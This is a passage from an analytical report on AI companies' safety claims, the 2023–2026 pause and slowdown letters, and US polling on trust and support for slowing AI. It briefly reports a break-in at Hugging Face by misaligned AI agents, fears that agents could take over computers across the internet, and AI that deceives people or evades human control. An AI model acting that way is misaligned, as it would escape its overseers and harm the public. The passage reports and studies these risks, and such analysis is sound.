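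Other critics think the companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open models, which anyone can download. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for such rules. Two years later, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that suit the company.

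Amodei rejected this, pointing out that Anthropic had supported a Californian safety law that protects start-ups by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small rivals, but a weaker one to Ng's complaint about open models, because some of their developers, such as Meta, are far above the threshold. Meta also had an interest in the argument, since it was releasing open models when LeCun made his accusation.

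Some people who warn about AI have no product to promote. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. A company's warning can also be true even if the company stands to profit from it.

Developers' warnings are probably a poor way to win over the public. In the *Science Communication* experiment described earlier, an article about the harm AI could do lowered support for developing it. The warnings could still impress investors, or businesses that want the most powerful system available.

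People can't observe a company's motives, but they can sometimes see what it gives up to be cautious. Anthropic lost a large contract when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is hard to dismiss as mere publicity, even though the company gained users afterwards. Publishing a list of principles requires almost no sacrifice, so a careless company can do it as easily as a careful one.

### Company statements and outside checks

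Checks by outsiders should be more convincing than a company's own statements, because a company can mislead people without lying. If it runs 20 safety tests and publishes only the 15 that its model passed, every published result is true, but readers get the wrong impression. An outside tester can prevent this only if it has enough access, chooses its own tests and can publish bad results. For example, OpenAI redacted some of METR's findings, so METR was not fully free to publish.

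Survey results differ on how much the public values outsiders. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, assurance by an independent third party was the least popular of the eight options, though 74% said it would make them more willing to trust AI. In Anthropic's survey, people trusted independent experts more than anyone else to make decisions about AI. The wording may explain the difference, since "third party" is vague and may suggest a consultant paid by the company, while "independent experts" sounds more like scientists.

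The Singapore experiment suggests that people prefer outside standards to a company's own. Companies gained 0.47 for following national standards instead of internal ones, but only another 0.15 for following international ones. The descriptions said only that a company "adheres to" the standards, not that anyone had checked. The result may differ in other countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that most people in Singapore had at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI, while half or more in the US had little.

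Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of an outside check in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They surveyed 302 people about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers found that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but did less for worries about how well a system worked.

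A label is easier to use than a system card of several hundred pages, but people have to trust the auditor who awards it. If the auditor depends on the company for income or applies a weak standard, the label can raise trust without showing that the system is safe.

### Raising trust and earning it

None of these studies tested whether people trust safe systems more than unsafe ones. In the Singapore experiment, participants gave better grades to companies described as offering full explanations, but they never saw those explanations, so the grades couldn't reflect what the explanations would have revealed about the products. Participants also gave almost no credit for training data designed for the task, which the researchers considered the highest quality. People who can't judge the quality of a company's work may reward the company for looking open.

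Good disclosure should raise trust in careful developers and lower it in careless ones. To test this, researchers would have to show strong safety results to some people and weak results to others, then compare how much each group trusts the developer. Disclosure that raised trust equally in both groups would improve the developer's image but would not help people decide what to rely on.

Too much trust in AI is already a practical problem. Gillespie and colleagues found that about two-thirds of employees had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes because of AI. In the same survey, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, so people can say they distrust it and still rely on it too much.

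Suppose a medical chatbot answers a million questions a year, and 1% of its answers, or 10,000, are harmful. If users accept 20% of its answers without checking, they accept about 2,000 harmful ones. If the company then publishes a reassuring safety report without improving the chatbot, and users start accepting 40% of its answers unchecked, that number doubles to 4,000. At that level of trust, the company would have to halve the chatbot's rate of harmful answers to get back to 2,000.

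## How do calls for a pause argue from neglected safety?

Several public appeals to stop or slow AI development also rest on the belief that safety work lags behind AI progress. Four of them show how the argument has changed since 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) the month GPT-4 came out. In October 2025, it released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), about AI that would greatly outperform all people at essentially every mental task. Employees of frontier developers addressed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to the US government in July 2026. Two months later, Amodei (2026), who was running one of those developers, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

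| Text | Demand | Signatories | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 | At least six months, spent on agreeing safety rules |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban the development of superintelligence | 134,015 | Scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for developing tools to control the pace of AI | More than 1,200 | Nothing, since it asks for no restriction yet |
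| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Improve AI capabilities more slowly | One author | Outside evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time over safeguards |

### What the signatories wanted

The 2023 signatories wanted every major developer to join a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They accused the industry of neglect, writing that advanced AI needed careful planning and matching resources, and that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

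The letter's signatories called for a pause of at least six months. They also wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the risks were manageable, which is a much harder test to meet than a time limit. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If they had not agreed on the rules after six months, the letter's supporters could have disagreed about whether the pause was over.

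The 2025 statement is a single sentence with no time limit and no accusation against the companies. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The demand makes sense only if nobody can yet show how to control such a system, but someone who thinks the companies are doing their best could still sign.

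People from very different backgrounds signed the 2025 call for a ban on AI superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the Future of Life Institute counted eight Nobel laureates among the signatories. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. CAIS was hardly a neutral observer, because it had organised an earlier statement about the risk of extinction.

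Because the statement requires public support before the ban is lifted, the ban would stay in place as long as most people believed that developers neglect safety, even if scientists were satisfied. The statement sets no threshold for either condition, so its signatories could disagree about when to lift the ban.

The employees' letter of July 2026 is much more cautious. Its signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked for the means to slow down in case the world needs them. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that asking for the means to slow down, rather than for a slowdown itself, let people sign even if they disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary. One OpenAI signatory said he was not in favour of stopping,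 while another thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban.

Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening the letter appeared, which compared signatures with the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | People on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
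| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares don't measure agreement, because some employees may not have seen the letter in time and others may have avoided taking a public position. The signatories included senior people, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several co-founders of Anthropic. Both companies also endorsed the letter, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, though OpenAI said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

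Amodei went further than the employees' letter by calling for a slowdown now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

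He attributes the lag to neglect much less than the 2023 letter does. He wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to studying and reducing AI's risks, but that investing in prevention was no longer enough because prevention also needed time to catch up. This position is convenient for the head of an AI company, since it explains the danger without admitting that his company did too little, but it could still be correct.

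### The argument they share

None of the four texts sets out its reasoning as a list of premises, but together they suggest this argument:

1. AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems.
2. If this continues, AI systems could do catastrophic harm.
3. Competition stops developers from closing the gap by themselves.
4. Slower development would give people time to close it, and the benefit would be worth the cost.
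5. Development should therefore slow down until the gap has closed.

In the employees' letter, the signatories treat the gap as a serious possibility and conclude only that the world should prepare to slow down. The 2025 signatories want a complete stop, but just for superintelligence.

Control can lag behind capability even when safety research isn't neglected. Suppose dangerous systems are two years away and learning to control them will take three. Doubling the funding for safety research might cut the three years to two and a half, but probably not to one and a half, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Even if every useful project then had funding, the dangerous systems would arrive six months too early. Developers would have to slow to 80% of their current speed for both to take two and a half years (2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8).

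The claim that powerful systems could do catastrophic harm doesn't depend on safety being neglected. Even a well-funded laboratory can handle something very dangerous. Neglect makes an accident more likely, but the possible damage depends on what the system can do.

The third premise depends on neglect far more than the others, because it predicts that developers will do less for safety than they themselves think wise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for company A and company B:

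| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, though both would have got 3 by slowing down. A government could change this by fining any company that races. With a fine worth 2 points, A would get only 2 from racing if B slowed down and 0 if B raced, so slowing down would be better either way.

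Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, writes that each week a company holds back a model, rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

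But developers don't always race. OpenAI paused some of its training without waiting for anyone else, and Axios reports that Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced it to. A company that expects to suffer from its own accident has a selfish reason to stop, which the table leaves out. Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then usually become more interested in that practice. He gives no figures, and he concedes that a leading company that sets a good example also speeds up the field.

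Competition therefore probably weakens safety work without preventing it. This is enough to support the argument for a pause if the remaining work is too little or too slow.

Neglect alone would not justify a slowdown, because the obvious remedy is more safety work. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies are "massively underinvesting" in safety, but he says that before the break-in he would have opposed a forced slowdown as premature and wanted companies to move resources into safety instead. Someone who argues for a slowdown because safety is neglected also has to show that extra resources would come too late or that companies will not provide them.

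### Would rivals overtake?

The most common objection to a pause is that a company or country that slows down lets less careful rivals take the lead. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the most capable systems might end up with a government that Americans trust even less than they trust OpenAI. This is one reason Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He prefers a slowdown that keeps the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft.

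A slowdown by the US alone works only if it is shorter than the US lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that China would probably have to slow down too.

His plan would start by pausing US AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious. The two countries would then negotiate. If China insisted on racing whatever the US did, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The plan's weak point is that China could use the pause to catch up while it negotiated.

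Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. This suspicion was predictable because Amodei had combined his call with demands for restrictions on China. Those restrictions make a slowdown safer for the US but less attractive to China, whose cooperation Lifland thinks is necessary.

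Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects to a pause for another reason. He thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because governments could speed up or slow down development depending on how well society was coping. But he complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack plans nobody has made and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

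### Does safety research need more capable models?

Another objection is that researchers can't learn to control a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. Amodei himself raises it against the 2023 letter. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

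This is an argument about when to slow down. Suppose dangerous systems are two years away at the current pace. Researchers need a year to make them safe, but can do the work only on models that will appear in 18 months. At the current pace, they would have just six months. There are two ways to give them the full year:

- Developers halve their speed immediately. The useful models arrive after three years and the dangerous ones after four.
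- Developers continue at full speed for 18 months and then halve their speed. The useful models arrive after 18 months and the dangerous ones after two and a half years.

Slowing down late gives researchers as much time to work as an early pause and delays AI's benefits by much less. But nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, and if they came sooner than expected, developers who had planned to slow down late would miss their chance. Supporters of an early pause can also point out that some of the work asked for in 2023, such as setting up regulators and auditors, didn't depend on better models.

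Amodei's objection applies differently to the 2025 statement, whose signatories want to ban only superintelligence. Researchers could still study anything less capable, but the signatories would have to decide where superintelligence begins, and developers might cross that line by accident.

Others object that a pause would delay medical advances. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so he would count even a short delay as a loss. Rodriguez replies that stopping the development of more powerful models would not switch off existing ones, which scientists and companies have barely begun to use. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that the pause would not affect other AI research or existing products. How well this answers the objection depends on how many of the cures need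 models that don't exist yet.

### Can anyone verify a slowdown?

An agreement to slow down does little if a company can break it in secret. The 2023 signatories called for a verifiable pause and for government tracking of large pools of computing power, but such tracking didn't yet exist. The employees who signed the 2026 letter said the technical tools were still missing.

Amodei's answer is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. They could check whether the company trains and tests its models as it claims. This has a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

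Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they have not fully granted it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. As described earlier, METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the company's model designs. This restriction matters more for pacing than for many safety checks, because a new design could be what makes the next model much more capable.

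Even complete access would not settle what to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If a rule limited the improvement of a company's best model to 10% a year on some index, the company could train a stronger model and not test it, or make an existing model more useful with better software tools. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but companies could still progress by using the same chips more efficiently.

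Evaluators inside American companies also can't show what Chinese developers are doing. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be a challenge in any agreement with an authoritarian government. This objection is therefore stronger against a long global slowdown than against an agreement among a few American companies that already admit inspectors.

### The objection from present harms

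In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised the pause letter for ignoring the harm AI was already doing. All four had worked on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper that led to Gebru's dispute with Google. The letter's notes list that paper first among the research showing that AI poses profound risks, so the signatories relied on the critics' work to support a demand they rejected.

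The letter's text partly supports the criticism. The signatories asked whether people *should* let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs and eventually replace humanity, which presents these harms as choices for the future. Bias and privacy, two main subjects of ethics research, don't appear in the letter. But the signatories also asked for audits, legal liability and ways to recognise AI-generated material, all of which could help people whom AI harms today.

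The proposed pause would have done much less about harms from existing AI products than about risks from future systems. A company with a biased hiring program could have kept using it for all six months, because the pause applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Someone who thinks developers neglect ethics therefore has less reason to support this kind of pause than someone who fears losing control of future systems. People with both concerns could want both a pause and rules for existing products.

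The disagreement is also about attention, since journalists and politicians who focus on extinction may have less time for discrimination or surveillance. American opinion shows little sign that extinction has displaced other worries. In the June 2026 Ipsos poll, far more people saw a high risk of greater inequality than of extinction, and in Anthropic's survey, job loss worried more people than AI going rogue. However, these polls can't show how much people would have worried about present harms without warnings about extinction, or whether politicians' priorities changed.

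### Do these texts follow public opinion or shape it?

The 2023 letter appeared between the two Pew surveys that show a large rise in public concern. The letter could have contributed to this rise, since its famous signatories brought the idea of an "out-of-control race" to people who had never read about AI safety. But the surveys can't separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

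The timing of the 2025 statement suggests that opinion changed first. In Jones's daily survey, support for AI development had been falling since about April of that year, six months before the statement. Supporters also used polls to make their case. The day after the forum user plex (2025) shared the statement, someone replied with poll results showing only 5% support for fast, unregulated development.

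Rodriguez similarly begins her case for a slowdown with the finding that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But many of them may be thinking of their jobs rather than safety.

In 2026 the influence probably went in both directions. The writer Jasmine Sun says in *ModelTalk* that many Americans were already angry about data centres and AI companies when they heard about the break-in and the warnings from insiders. Until then, she says, many people on the left had distrusted AI safety advocates because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. This is one journalist's impression, but it fits the polls, which showed opposition to data centres rising before the employees' letter was published.

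Calls from inside the companies may be especially likely to convince people that safety is behind, because insiders know more about the safety work than outsiders do. They also reached a large audience. Most respondents in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed this news, whereas most people missed many earlier disputes about safety. But some readers may have discounted the message. Alberto notes that one interpretation of Amodei's essay was as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

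Some of the public also heard a stronger demand than the signatories had made. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explained that the employees' letter did not call for a stop or a pause. A CNN report carried by a Philadelphia television station was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Anyone who read only the headline would think more than a thousand employees had decided it was time to slow down. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, had said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

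## Do people who distrust AI companies want a pause?

Most Americans distrust AI companies, and most want AI development to slow down. This doesn't show that the distrust makes them want a slowdown, because two opinions held by large majorities have to overlap. In the July 2023 poll described earlier, which Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* also covered, 72% of voters wanted a slowdown and 82% didn't trust the companies to regulate themselves, so at least 54% must have held both views (72 + 82 − 100). If the two opinions were unrelated, we would expect about 59% to hold both (0.72 × 0.82). To find a link, we need to know whether people who trust the companies less are more likely to want a slowdown.

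### From 21% to 82%

Even overall support for a slowdown depends heavily on the question asked. In August 2026, Just Capital asked about pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. A Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

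Two other sponsors campaign for caution about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, also published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Bryson Gillette. The AI Policy Institute polled likely voters itself for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result | Does the sponsor campaign for caution? |
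|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control of it? | 82% agreed | Yes |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025; US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed | No |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September – 5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI? | Nearly three-quarters in favour | Yes |
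| Just Capital | 18 August 2026; 1,000 adults | Support pausing or slowing AI to allow more careful evaluation of each model? | 72% in favour | No |
| Bryson Gillette | As above | Support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Just under two-thirds in favour | Yes |
| AI Policy Institute | As above | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | Yes |
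| AI Policy Institute | As above | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards | Yes |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | Views on slowing or stopping AI | Slow it down; very few wanted a complete stop | No |

The highest and lowest figures come from the same voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% chose a ban over no regulation and 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards, so at least 42% chose a ban only when the alternative was no regulation. They apparently wanted some protection and accepted a ban when they had no milder option. The standards option specifically covered biological weapons and AI that evades human control, so it offered much of the same protection without stopping development. The 21% who still preferred a ban are close to the 27% in Anthropic's survey who picked slowing development as one of up to three actions.

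Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, which is a conditional ban. That question gave them no alternative policy to choose. "Smarter than humans" may also sound much further away than "more powerful than today's systems".

Respondents' preference for mandatory standards over a ban suits the position of the poll's sponsor. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* quotes the institute's director, Daniel Colson, as saying in 2024 that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" between stopping AI and leaving the industry alone.

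In Bryson Gillette's survey, people read long descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI and rated lists of benefits and risks before they gave an overall view. One description said many researchers believed the step from Expert-level to Superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. The survey presented both sides of the argument, but few Americans would have had all of this in mind beforehand. People could also support several policies at once, and more than a third must have supported both an immediate pause and slow, regulated development. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything cautious.

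Small changes in wording had some effect on the first polls about a pause. In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov asked about it in three different wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause and 19% to 23% opposed. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, then asked 2,444 adults a more neutral question for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, while one of YouGov's versions gave the number as more than 1,000, and they added that other leaders disagreed. Support was lower, at 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

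Elsey and Moss think the neutral wording may explain the difference. But 60% of respondents still supported a pause in one of YouGov's versions that also included a statement of opposition, so including an opposing view can't be the whole explanation. The samples and answer options may also have mattered. In every version, at least twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

Elsey and Moss also warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because an interviewer has asked. In an American experiment published in 1980, about a third of people gave an opinion on a law that did not exist. Unlike that law, a pause in AI development is a real proposal, but most people answering in April 2023 had probably never thought about it.

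### Trust, fear and support for a slowdown

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, compared people who trust AI companies with people who don't. They used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, which asked about three kinds of trust:

- Trust in companies combined general trust in them with two beliefs: that the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and that AI's creators can control all its current and future versions.
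- Trust in government combined trust in governments with two questions about whether they have the power to regulate AI.
- Trust in AI technology covered chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

Perceived risk was the average of four answers about whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the US, or future generations.

Respondents then rated their support for public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI down, and for bans on smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient machines. On scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, support averaged 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for the bans, so the typical respondent was only mildly in favour of either.

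The researchers used regression to estimate how much support for slowing AI differs between people who differ on one measure but are alike on the others. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, so −0.27 for trust in companies means that people one standard deviation higher in that trust were 0.27 standard deviations lower in support. All the models also adjust for age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI.

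| | Slowing: trust only | Slowing: trust and risk | Bans: trust only | Bans: trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

People who distrusted AI companies were more likely to want a slowdown, but the perceived risk of AI was a considerably stronger predictor. In the model with both, support for a slowdown on the seven-point scale was about 0.2 points higher for each standard deviation decrease in trust in companies and about 0.8 points higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived risk. Trust in companies made no detectable difference to support for bans once the model included perceived risk.

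The question about putting safety over profits comes close to measuring perceived neglect. On average, people leaned towards "no". But the researchers averaged the answers with those to the two other questions, so the results don't show how much this belief mattered by itself.

Trust in government had the opposite sign from trust in companies, which makes sense if people want a slowdown only when they think somebody can enforce it. But this pattern appears only among people who trust the companies about equally. In the simple correlations, trust in government had almost no relationship with support for a slowdown (−0.05). People who trusted the government also tended to trust the companies (0.50), and trust in the companies went with less support (−0.41). With only these two kinds of trust in the model, the coefficient for government is:

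(−0.05 − (−0.41 × 0.50)) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ +0.21

This is close to the published +0.23. The result also depends on how the researchers measured trust in government. When they dropped the two questions about power to regulate and kept only the direct question about trusting governments, the coefficient in the full model fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

Many Americans trust neither companies nor the government with AI, and for them the two relationships nearly cancel out. If someone is one standard deviation below average on both kinds of trust but average on everything else, low trust in companies adds 0.14 to their predicted support for a slowdown and low trust in government subtracts 0.16, which leaves it almost exactly average.

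### What one survey can't show

Bullock and colleagues worded their hypotheses as causes, such as trust in the industry "decreasing" support for regulation, but they acknowledge that they could not test causes with these data. At least three accounts fit the same coefficients:

- People distrust the companies, so they think AI is more dangerous and want it slowed down.
- People think AI is dangerous, so they distrust the companies that build it and want it slowed down.
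- People hear calls for a slowdown, like the idea, and conclude that companies that carry on regardless don't deserve trust.

The estimate drops from −0.27 to −0.14 when risk is added to the model, which could happen whether distrust causes fear or fear causes distrust. If distrust causes fear, −0.27 is the better estimate of distrust's effect, because it includes the effect distrust has by creating fear. If fear causes distrust, −0.14 is better, because −0.27 includes an effect that belongs to fear.

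Participants also answered all the questions in one sitting. Many questions asked for agreement on a seven-point scale, so people who tend to agree with statements could score high on both perceived risk and support for bans. The researchers ran a statistical check and found little sign of a serious problem, though they say such checks are not definitive. The survey also emphasized AI's risks, which may have influenced the answers, and it took place three years before the incidents of 2026.

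Gallup's survey suggests that trust in AI itself makes little difference to support for safety rules. Vigers and Lall report that 30% of people who wanted to keep the rules trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who put speed first. This looks like a large difference, but few people put speed first. In a group of 1,000 people with the same percentages:

| | Keep the rules | Develop as fast as possible | Unsure | Total |
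|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 240 | 50 | 20 | 310 |
| Don't trust AI, or unsure | 560 | 40 | 90 | 690 |

About 77% of the people who trust AI want to keep the rules (240 of 310), as do 81% of the rest (560 of 690). People who trust AI are more likely to want speed (16%, compared with 6% of the rest). But the survey didn't specify which rules, and people can support keeping rules without wanting a pause.

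### Do heavy users want a slowdown most?

In Just Capital's poll, 78% of people who use AI every day supported pausing or slowing it, compared with 72% of all adults. Daily users were also more likely to want a coalition of AI companies to monitor safety (29%, compared with 18% of all adults), which suggests that distrust of the industry is not the main reason people support a slowdown. Daily users may like the products, expect to keep using them, and want them checked more carefully.

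The six-point difference is uncertain. Just Capital did not publish the number of daily users, but if there were 250, the margin of error for their 78% would be about 5 points even in a random sample, and this sample consisted of volunteers. Daily users also gave more emphatic answers about the downsides of a pause. For instance, 46% said that more competition from Chinese AI models would be a major problem, compared with 33% of all adults. Daily users may have thought more about AI, or they may be more inclined to agree with a pollster's suggestions.

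Other surveys found heavy users less keen on restrictions. In Bullock and colleagues' data, people who encountered AI more often were less supportive of a slowdown, but not after controlling for their greater trust. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause was among the three most popular policies for people who had never used AI, but not for daily users, 39% of whom supported unrestricted development. Just Capital's question may have appealed to daily users because it promised better evaluation of products they rely on.

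Just Capital also found that 55% of adults, and 72% of daily users, thought a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. At least 17% of adults therefore supported a slowdown without expecting it to increase their trust (72 − 55). Some of them may want less AI however safe it is. These answers are predictions, like those about assurances in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, and a real slowdown might alarm some people instead.

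### How much of the support is about neglect?

Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they would most want it to address. The last column below multiplies their answers by 72%, on the assumption that everyone who supported pausing or slowing AI answered:

| Main concern | Share of supporters | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 21% | 15% |
| Safety, losing control, or AI causing harm | 20% | 14% |
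| Accuracy and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Job loss and economic displacement | 10% | 7% |
| Society relying too much on AI | 10% | 7% |
| No specific concern | 23% | 17% |

Only about one in seven Americans both supported a slowdown and gave safety as the main reason. Including people who named privacy, a traditional subject of ethics research, roughly doubles that share. If we also count accuracy, which many safety and ethics researchers work on, 57% of supporters named something that developers could improve with more or better safety and ethics work.

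Someone who wants a company to use a pause to address a problem thinks the company hasn't finished addressing it, but doesn't necessarily think the company neglects it. They may think that developers work hard on privacy and still need more time, which is close to Amodei's argument for slowing down.

The poll probably understates how many supporters worry about jobs. Just Capital described the slowdown as a chance to evaluate each model more carefully, but evaluation can't stop a good model from replacing workers. The percentages also add up to 100, so the poll seems to have counted each person under only one concern. Concern about jobs is much more common when people can rate every risk separately. In the Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, compared with 73% who saw a high risk that it would hack secure computer systems.

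The 23% who named no specific concern are a sizeable part of the support for a pause. They may have a general unease they can't put into words, or a weak opinion that a good argument could change. It isn't clear how a company could satisfy them, even by publishing excellent safety results.

A pollster could ask people who support a slowdown whether they would still want one if independent experts confirmed that developers were doing enough safety work. Those who said no would be supporting a slowdown because they think developers neglect safety.

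### Does support survive competition with China?

Mentioning China doesn't seem to reduce support for a slowdown much, although politicians and executives who oppose one usually argue that it would let China overtake the US. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China." When the Axios Harris Poll 100 asked about speed earlier that year without giving China as a reason, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% wanted them to move faster despite errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

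The two questions differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of China. "Careful" also sounds better than "rapid", and "getting AI right" sounds better than making mistakes. In the June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the AI Policy Institute had described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who worried about China could have chosen it for that reason.

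Many people want both caution and American leadership in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, so at least 59% held both views. CBS News similarly found that most Americans thought the US must develop AI faster than China but also wanted development to slow down. These views are compatible if the US is far enough ahead, or if China slows down too.

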